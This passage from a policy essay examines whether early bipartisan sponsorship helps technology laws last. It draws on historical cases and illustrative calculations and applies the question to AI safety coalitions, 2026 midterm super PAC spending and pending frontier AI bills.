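| Recombinant DNA bill (1977) | No | No | | | Fear of the research faded |
| Human cloning ban (2001) | Yes | No | | | Opponents had a cross-party coalition too |
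| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Yes | No | | | Disputes over state laws and enforcement |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2022) | Yes | No | | | House and Senate disagree |
| Ban on state AI laws (2025) | No | No | | | Republicans split |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Yes | No | | Too recent to score | |

The table omits executive orders, agency rules and the NIH guidelines because no legislator sponsored them. It also omits the 2017 resolution against the broadband privacy rules, because that resolution removed a regulation instead of creating one. The resolution is a one-party law that has lasted nine years.

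Colorado's AI Act is unscored, even though it has already failed, because the other state AI laws are too recent to count as successes. Scoring only Colorado's would count recent laws that fail early and leave out those that last.

Nine of the ten older laws fall into four groups. The tenth, the Child Online Protection Act, fits none of them because its House bill had supporters from both parties but may not have had them on the day it was introduced.

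| | Lasting | Failed | Share lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sponsors from both parties | 3 (COPPA, GINA, cyber law) | 1 (chemical plant security) | 75% |
| Early sponsors from one party | 4 (1954 act, Price–Anderson, both riders) | 1 (1946 act) | 80% |

The cross-party laws did no better than the others, but this result depends on a few debatable decisions. If any lapse counts as a failure, the cyber law and the Price–Anderson Act both failed, and two of the four cross-party laws and three of the five one-party laws have lasted. If the central duty of the 1946 act was civilian control rather than the federal monopoly, all five one-party laws have lasted.

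The chemical program is harder to classify. It counts as cross-party because of the Senate's 2023 renewal bill, which never got past introduction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Based on the 2006 spending act that created the program, it might instead count as a one-party law. All three cross-party laws would then have lasted, compared with four of the six one-party laws, so reclassifying this one program would make the same history seem to support the claim.

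### Why the counts are not estimates

Estimating how often cross-party laws last would require all of them or a random sample, and these nine laws are neither. The chemical and cyber laws are in the table because they expired, which makes cross-party laws look less durable. The 1954 act is well known partly because it still governs nuclear power, so including it makes one-party laws look more durable. Both choices bias the count against the claim by an unknown amount.

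Studying only well-known laws also hides failures. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that people think government programs are immortal because they look at Social Security and the interstate highways, not at the programs that ended. Research on how policies build support has had a similar problem. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer cite the political scientist Andrea Campbell's complaint that scholars had mostly analyzed policies that did build support.

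Because these cases were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how early cross-party sponsorship affects a law's odds of lasting. They can still disprove a universal claim, and the 1954 act disproves the claim that a law needs early cross-party sponsors to last.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a campaigner lists every technology law that has lasted and finds that most had early sponsors from both parties. That sounds like good evidence for the claim, but it may reflect only how common such sponsors are. Here is an invented example with 100 laws:

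| | Laws passed | Lasted | Failed | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party | 80 | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| One-party | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Knowing whether a law had early sponsors from both parties would not help anyone predict whether it would last. The campaigner can truthfully say that four out of five durable laws had such sponsors (64 of 80), but so did four out of five of the laws that failed (16 of 20).

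The useful comparison is between the share of laws with early cross-party sponsors that lasted and the share of other laws that did, which requires a list of failures as well as successes. Starting from the lasting laws and looking up who sponsored them is a mistake. An opponent of bipartisanship could misuse the same invented figures by pointing out that four out of five failed laws were cross-party.

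### Passage and survival together

A coalition that cares about results will want to know how likely a bill is to become a lasting law. Suppose, again using invented rates, that 6% of cross-party bills and 2% of other bills pass, and that 80% of the laws in each group last.

| | Bills | Become law | Last | Chance that a bill becomes a lasting law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 6% × 80% = 4.8% |
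| One-party | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 2% × 80% = 1.6% |

A cross-party bill is three times as likely to produce a lasting law, and the whole difference comes from passage.

The example also shows that durability has less room to improve than passage. If early sponsors made every cross-party law last, a cross-party bill's chance of passing and lasting would rise from 4.8% to 6%. That increase of a quarter is the most that better durability could add, because a survival rate cannot exceed 100%. A passage rate of 2%, however, could triple and still be low.

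Real survival rates may be high enough for this to matter. In the same interview, Patashnik described a study of federal spending programs by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, which found that about 15% had ended within 20 years. If laws regulating technology survived at the same rate, preventing every termination would raise the number of survivors by only about 18%.

Durability has more room to improve if it also means that nobody weakens the law. Berry and his coauthors found that a young program had a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing substantially. At 4.5% a year, about 63% of programs would last ten years without either, so perfect protection could raise the number that do by almost 60%. This upper limit is generous, since some of the changes were presumably improvements, and it is still well below the threefold gain from passage in the example.

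### Other reasons laws last

Patashnik explains durability in several ways that have little to do with sponsors. He and Zelizer identify three weaknesses that can undermine a law from the start: it may give its supporters too little reason to organize, leave its opponents' institutions intact, or pass by a narrow margin. Only the narrow margin concerns the size of the original coalition.

Building a broad coalition can even cause the first weakness. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to test intensive aid in about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its supporters made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No city received enough money to make the program worth fighting for, and it was merged into another funding stream a few years later.

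Patashnik also studies backlash, or organized resistance to a policy. In his theory, opponents need a motive, the means to organize and an opportunity to act, as SoRelle (2025) explains in *Countermobilization*, a review of Patashnik's book of the same name. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, lists concentrated costs and threats to a group's status among the motives. He gives an example involving technology, the consumer rebellion in the 1970s against a federal rule that new cars must not start until the driver had buckled up.

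SoRelle objects that his definition of backlash may be broad enough to include ordinary lobbying. If so, almost any law that organized opponents defeat could count as a success for the theory. The theory is more useful if one uses it to make predictions before knowing which laws ran into trouble.

**Dependence by regulated companies** fits the durability of the nuclear laws well. Industry wanted to escape the government monopoly created in 1946, invested in reactors under the 1954 licensing system, and needed the Price–Anderson liability cap. Companies' support did not keep the two security laws from lapsing. Chemical companies could run their plants without the federal security program, whereas investors would have hesitated to build a reactor without a liability cap.

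Beneficiaries helped protect GINA in 2017, when patient groups opposed the bill on wellness programs. COPPA has lasted although parents are a large and mostly unorganized group, perhaps because no organized group has wanted repeal badly enough. Beneficiaries can also help bring down a law. In 1988 Congress overwhelmingly passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act to give older people prescription drug coverage. The richest of them would pay up to $800 extra to help fund it. As Patashnik and Zelizer recount, opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Even poorer people who stood to gain turned against the law, and about a year later Congress repealed it by large margins.

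**Legal form** cannot explain the differences among the scored laws, since all of them are statutes, but it helps explain why President Trump could end President Biden's AI reporting duty in a day. Among spending programs, the political scientist Stuart Kasdin found that those built into the tax code or set up as entitlements survive better, according to the Niskanen Center. The Dickey–Wicker rider is an exception, having lasted 30 years in one of the weakest forms available, a restriction on a single year's money.

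**Low cost and narrow scope** fit COPPA and GINA, which require little of most companies. But nuclear licenses and the insurance that the Price–Anderson Act requires are expensive. The nuclear laws impose concentrated costs on a well-organized industry, which should provoke a backlash, but they also give the industry things it needs.

Sunset dates distinguish the laws that were interrupted from those that weren't better than anything else in the table. Three of the scored laws had end dates outside the yearly spending cycle for much of their history: the Price–Anderson Act, the chemical program and the cyber law. All three lapsed at least once, although one began with one-party sponsors and the other two had cross-party support. None of the permanent laws lapsed, and Congress kept renewing the two riders along with the spending bills that carried them.

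This comparison is partly circular, because only a law with an end date can expire. Congress may also put end dates on laws it has doubts about, so an end date may be a sign of weak support as well as a cause of failure. Still, an end date would have predicted the lapses better than a list of sponsors.

These explanations can be compatible with early sponsorship. Patashnik and Zelizer suggest that a divisive vote can make a government's promise less credible, which discourages organizations from adapting to the new law. A cross-party bill might therefore persuade companies that a duty is permanent, and the money they then spend on complying might make it so. In that case, investment would be the immediate reason the law lasted, but early sponsorship would have contributed by encouraging that investment.

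### Enactment as a first draft

Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, question how much Congress settles by passing a controversial law. They study the three biggest campaigns since 1900 to repeal domestic measures, which targeted Prohibition, a provision of the Taft–Hartley labor law of 1947 and the Affordable Care Act. In their view, "A congressional enactment can be just a first draft", which agencies, courts, states and voters then revise.

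Prohibition and the Affordable Care Act do not fit the idea that partisan measures are less durable than bipartisan ones. Party seems to have played no role when Congress easily passed Prohibition in 1917, and the states ratified it in 13 months. But the states put little effort into enforcing it, with their legislatures giving eight times as much money to fish and game laws in 1926, and the country repealed it in 1933. The Affordable Care Act, which one party passed alone, survived the 2017 campaign to repeal it.

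The Taft–Hartley Act is an intermediate case because Republicans produced it but most House Democrats voted for it. One of its provisions lets states ban agreements that make union membership a condition of employment. Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980, but the provision is still in force.

Mayhew and Yan chose these cases because the conflicts were extreme, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often ordinary laws survive. Their explanation is also mostly geographic. All three measures divided rural states from urban ones, and the states had the power to resist or reshape national policy. Sponsors from both parties would not help much in such a conflict if they came from the same kind of place.

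Later revisions may matter more to a law's durability than its original sponsors. Social Security was in danger in its early years because people began paying the tax in 1937 but were not due to receive monthly benefits until 1942. A Democratic Congress moved the start to 1940 and extended coverage, and another Democratic Congress raised benefits in 1950. Patashnik and Zelizer credit these changes with making the program secure.

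### The study that would settle the question

The strongest statistical support for the claim comes from Ragusa and Birkhead's 2020 book on repeals. As Patashnik summarizes it, a law backed only by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, even if the total vote is the same. That finding concerns votes rather than sponsors, and Shipan's quick reanalysis found no comparable effect on amendments. A proper test would have to separate sponsorship, votes and amendments.

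A test of early cross-party sponsorship would start with every significant federal law from 1983 to 2016, including those that Congress has since repealed or forgotten. Ending in 2016 gives each law at least ten years in which to fail. For each law, researchers would find the bill in which its central duty first appeared and record who had signed on to that bill the day it was introduced. They should record both whether any original cosponsors came from the other party and what share did.

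Dobson and Lollis have collected much of the necessary information, but their published scores are for legislators rather than bills. Their data also omit bills that never attracted a cosponsor. Researchers would need to add them, because a bill with a single sponsor is the clearest example of a one-party bill.

The next step is to compare laws on similar subjects. Only 3,168 of the bills in the Dobson–Lollis data, about 2%, fall under science, technology and communications. If 3% of those became law, there would be about 95 technology laws, most of them minor, but a reliable test needs about 300. Researchers would have to include other subjects and compare laws within each one.

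Some laws are much more contentious than others on the same subject. For example, a rule on children's data and a rule on everyone's data might fall into the same category. So the matched laws should also be similar in how much they cost companies, how many groups lobbied against them before they were introduced, and whether they had a sunset clause.

Researchers should not match laws by their final votes or by how much companies later invested in complying, because early sponsors may protect a law by attracting votes or encouraging that investment. Comparing only laws that were alike in these respects would hide that effect.

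Looking only at bills that passed could also make cross-party laws seem no more durable than one-party laws, even if cross-party sponsorship does help laws last. If one-party bills are harder to pass, those that succeed probably have some other strength, such as an industry that needs them, and that strength may also help them last. Researchers could reduce this bias by modeling passage and survival together, using the bills that failed as well.

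The study should separately measure and date each way a law can fail, including non-enforcement and adverse court rulings, since sponsors might prevent a partisan repeal but be unable to stop one senator from blocking a renewal. The people judging whether an amendment weakened a law should not know who sponsored the law.

If cross-party sponsorship protects laws from the next majority, the gap between cross-party laws and other laws should widen when control of Congress or the presidency changes hands. If cross-party laws simply deal with easier subjects, they should do better even when the same party stays in power. Researchers could also look at laws whose sponsor from the other party died or left Congress unexpectedly. If those laws became more vulnerable soon after, the sponsor was probably helping to protect them. If not, any protection probably came from what the sponsors had agreed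 to put in the bill.

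## Early sponsors as a rule for AI safety coalitions

AI safety groups have to choose which bills to support before anyone runs such a study. Some advocates recommend endorsing only bills that have cosponsors from both parties.

### Where the rule comes from

Jason Green-Lowe recommended the rule in May 2025 in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, the fourth post in his forum series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. At the time, he ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. He estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and he argued that the field needed far more advocates immediately.

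One objection was that clumsy advocates could make AI safety look like one party's cause and lead the other party to reject it. Green-Lowe thought about four hours of training per person would solve most of the problem. Advocates from progressive places such as Berkeley could learn to avoid comparing AI with global warming or COVID while at work. They should also hire staff from whichever party their office lacks, avoid signing open letters that insult either party, and insist that the bills they endorse have cosponsors from both parties.

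Green-Lowe proposed the rule to protect advocates' reputation, and he does not argue in his post that it produces more durable laws. He even cites a law that passed without Republican votes, the Affordable Care Act, to show that a policy can survive prolonged attack. His rule also doesn't specify when a cosponsor must join, so a Republican who signed on a year after a bill was introduced would satisfy it.

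In the comments, one reader argued that the Biden administration had already created lasting Republican opposition by adopting some of the technocratic proposals that advocates brought to it. Another reader replied that Republicans opposed whatever Biden supported, but only weakly, citing their interest in protecting AI whistleblowers. Green-Lowe agreed with the second reader about Republicans but called it careless to have pushed for an executive order that only one party supported.

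A commenter defended the order because Congress seemed unlikely to act soon. Green-Lowe answered that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and release it anyway. The commenter thought that having to report bad results would give companies a strong reason to improve them. By the end, Green-Lowe was defending bipartisanship more as a preference than as a condition for endorsement. He said more bipartisan advocacy would be good, but he would not stop people who were confident about working with one party.

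### The case for the rule

The Senate's 60-vote threshold is the most practical reason to look for Republican cosponsors. An advocacy group that has worked only with Democrats will have trouble finding the Republican votes it needs, even after Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

Leading the Future, a political spending network that wants light regulation, makes the same argument. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) quotes the network's advice that anyone serious about safety should work on "building a broad coalition for action" because a law will need 60 votes. The network is right about the 60 votes, but its advice also suits a group that would prefer a weaker law.

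Looking for a cosponsor also teaches advocates what each party will accept. Green-Lowe suggested approaching Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, about whistleblower protections, and Josh Hawley about mandatory audits, because Hawley distrusts large technology companies. Four months later, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill to require government testing of advanced models.

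The rule is also easy to apply. Anyone can check a list of cosponsors in a few minutes, while judging whether a bill would reduce risk takes expertise, and experts may disagree.

### The case against it

A coalition that follows the rule gives the less willing party a veto over its endorsements. In Congress this veto is weaker than it sounds, because one willing member of that party is enough to satisfy the rule. But a member who can bring other votes is harder to recruit than one who can't, and can ask for more in return. The rule counts both equally, and it counts a member with little influence as much as a committee chair.

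Many Republicans want federal preemption of state laws in return for their support, so a coalition that seeks their support could help replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Democrats wrote the frontier AI laws in California and New York, and a Democrat, Mary Edly-Allen, was an author of the Illinois law, according to a California State Senate press release. A coalition that applied the rule strictly in those states would have withheld its support until a Republican joined bills that Democrats could pass alone.

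Even when a bill satisfies the rule, advocates may disagree about whether to support it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the Obernolte–Trahan draft the most serious AI safety bill so far, partly because it would have given CAISI, the government's AI testing center, $100 million a year. But the newsletter reported that the AI safety community was divided over whether the draft was good enough. Both sides already knew that the draft had bipartisan authors.

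Time spent finding a cosponsor could also lengthen the wait for regulation. Green-Lowe estimated that even a bill with passionate support from both parties, introduced in May 2025, might not produce working regulations until October 2027. If advocates first had to build a mass movement, he expected regulations to start changing companies' behavior sometime in 2030. He feared that AI companies would by then be too powerful to regulate.

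Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, has argued that acting too early is also risky because a failed bill can harden opposition and make the case for regulation look weak elsewhere. Green-Lowe replied that companies will oppose a serious bill whenever it appears, and counted 299 federal lobbyists at four of them. If Green-Lowe is right, waiting for a Republican cosponsor will not prevent industry opposition, though it may still prevent a partisan fight.

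### How much durability is worth

During the 2009 health insurance debate, the Washington Post columnist David Broder reported that President Obama would rather have 70 Senate votes for a bill with 85% of what he wanted than 52 votes for all of it. Nyhan quotes this to illustrate the belief that broad support makes a law last. He also cites the blogger Matthew Yglesias, who replied that "speculative ideas about stability" did not justify major policy concessions. At the time, Senator Baucus was reportedly considering dropping a proposed government-run insurance plan to attract more votes.

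A simple calculation supports Yglesias. Suppose a strong law has an 80% chance of lasting, and a compromise would keep 85% of its benefits. If both could pass, the compromise would be better only if its chance of lasting were above 94%, because 0.85 × 0.94 is about 0.8. Even if the compromise were certain to last, it would not be worth giving up more than 20% of the benefits to get it. More generally, the largest share of the benefits worth giving up for durability alone equals the chance that the strong law would fail. The true limit is lower, since a law that fails after ten years has still done some good.

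The answer changes if the strong bill probably can't pass. If compromising triples the chance of passage and both versions would be equally durable, the compromise could give up almost two-thirds of the benefits and still be the better choice. Yglesias was writing when Democrats held 59 Senate seats and the presidency. An AI safety coalition in 2027 will have better reason to make concessions in Congress, but mainly to get a bill passed. In a state where one party can pass a bill alone, his argument applies almost unchanged.

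Preemption complicates this calculation because a federal law could leave people less protected than before. A coalition should subtract the value of any state laws the bill would displace, including stronger laws that states might otherwise have passed later.

### Coalitions of organizations

A coalition can include organizations from the left and the right even when a bill's sponsors all come from one party. These organizations can't vote in Congress, but elections don't remove them, and they can defend a law after its sponsors have left office.

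On September 16, 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders. The signers ranged from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another signer, published the letter, which set three minimum demands for a federal law:

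- The government must set binding safety standards, instead of letting companies write their own rules.
- Independent audits of advanced models must be mandatory.
- States must keep the power to go beyond federal requirements.

The letter's signers did not mention cosponsors. They also left whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots out of the minimum, though they thought both deserved attention. Most of the signers were AI safety, consumer or good-government groups, so one conservative think tank's signature does not show broad support on the right.

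Bills that meet the sponsorship rule can still differ on these demands. The July version of the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both had early cross-party sponsorship. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits but displace some state laws, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would leave state laws alone but rely on government testing.

The signers may not treat their minimum as a strict condition either. Public Knowledge signed the letter after endorsing the FRONTIER Act, even though that bill limits state laws. Knapp (2026), who works for another signer, the Alliance for Secure AI, also leaves some room for compromise. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, he argues that Congress should judge a framework by whether it improves oversight, and warns that a fight over preemption could block bills that both parties otherwise support.

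The AI Pact, which candidates began signing in summer 2026, was an attempt to get commitments before the election. Signers promised to support mandatory safety reviews of AI models, a dividend for workers, and the right of consumers and companies to sue over harm caused by AI. They also promised to support bans on tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use for data centers. The pact did not call for a moratorium on data centers, partly so that candidates with close ties to labor unions could sign.

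By August the pact had more than 15 signers, but all were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. The organizers welcomed Republicans, but a progressive political committee paid for the campaign. Osborn said a committed Trump supporter had told him that the two of them agreed completely about AI and data centers, but no Republican candidates had joined the pact yet.

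### Political money in both parties

Much of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, each had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The table combines Curi's count of Leading the Future's candidates with results from Gage (2026), *The AI Factions*.

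| Group | Backers or leaders | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Backed more than 15, including Jared Moskowitz of Florida, who won | Backed more than 25, including Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Backed Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who won | Backed Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won, and at least four others, who lost |
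| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and educators' unions | Opposed Jimmy Gomez of California, who lost | Opposed four, who all lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | Opposed none | Opposed six, who all lost |

Leading the Future wants one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers and believes that both parties must take responsibility for the issue. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections.

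The AI industry can support candidates in both parties without using the same message for each. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one ad praising a Utah Democrat for fighting the MAGA movement and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A bill could therefore satisfy the advocates' rule even if its Democratic and Republican sponsors both had industry support.

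The networks' choices also did not consistently follow party lines. In one Florida House race, Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First supported the Republican. In Nebraska, Public First supported Ricketts against Osborn, the only non-Democrat to sign the AI Pact.

The Democrats Public First backed won and its Republicans mostly lost, so it gained fewer potential Republican cosponsors than it had hoped. Gage cautions that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing, in which Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also considers it unclear how strongly AI affected the results. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats. It lost its main competitive races, but its winners may stay in Congress for a long time.

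Unlike Public First, Guardrails Alliance aims to make AI industry money politically toxic, and its director told Curi that Democrats should move boldly to take up the issue. A Democratic push could produce stronger bills, but it could also create the association with one party that Green-Lowe wanted to avoid. Some Democrats also object that attacking members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI.

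In June, Lori Trahan wrote with Obernolte that lasting policy needed both parties. She now also argues for Democratic leadership. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) treats the midterm results as public support for regulating AI and urges Democrats to act before 2028. The two positions are compatible if Democrats lead and still negotiate for Republican votes. The essay's partisan framing also partly reflects its format, since it appeared alongside an essay about Republicans and AI by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

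### Questions to ask of a bill

A coalition could learn more from four questions than from the sponsors' party labels.

To judge whether a bill has powerful supporters, advocates can check whether the chair or senior minority member of the relevant committee supports it, and check again after an election. They can ask a less influential sponsor to name colleagues who would vote for the bill. A cosponsor who can't name any may do little more than make the bill nominally bipartisan.

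Comparing successive drafts of a bill will show much of what each side conceded, but sponsors may have bargained before they published anything. A coalition would have to ask the sponsors' staff what earlier versions contained. It could then judge whether each concession won votes or only made the bill look more bipartisan.

The coalition should ask who would defend the law if every sponsor had left office. It should look for companies, state officials or organized beneficiaries who would lose something if Congress weakened the law, and ask which part they would defend, since companies might care only about its preemption of state law.

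**What happens at expiry or after a change of majority?** The answer depends on whether the law has end dates, whether any duties would continue during a lapse, and which thresholds and standards a new administration could change without Congress.

The answers differ for the two main frontier AI bills of 2025 and 2026, although both satisfy the sponsorship rule.

| | FRONTIER Act, July version | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
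|---|---|---|
| Power | Neither lead sponsor led the main House committee | Neither sponsor chaired the Senate committee handling it |
| Concessions | Federal duties in exchange for displacing some state laws; whistleblower protections dropped from the June draft | No preemption |
| Defenders | State attorneys general who opt in; companies that value preemption | No obvious industry group with a reason to keep it |
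| Expiry or new majority | No end date in the sponsors' summary; officials could raise thresholds | Testing program ends after seven years unless renewed |

A coalition that cares most about state laws might prefer Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and try to remove its end date. One that thinks a federal law needs preemption to pass might prefer the FRONTIER Act and ask for the whistleblower protections to be restored. Either coalition could request its change before endorsing the bill.
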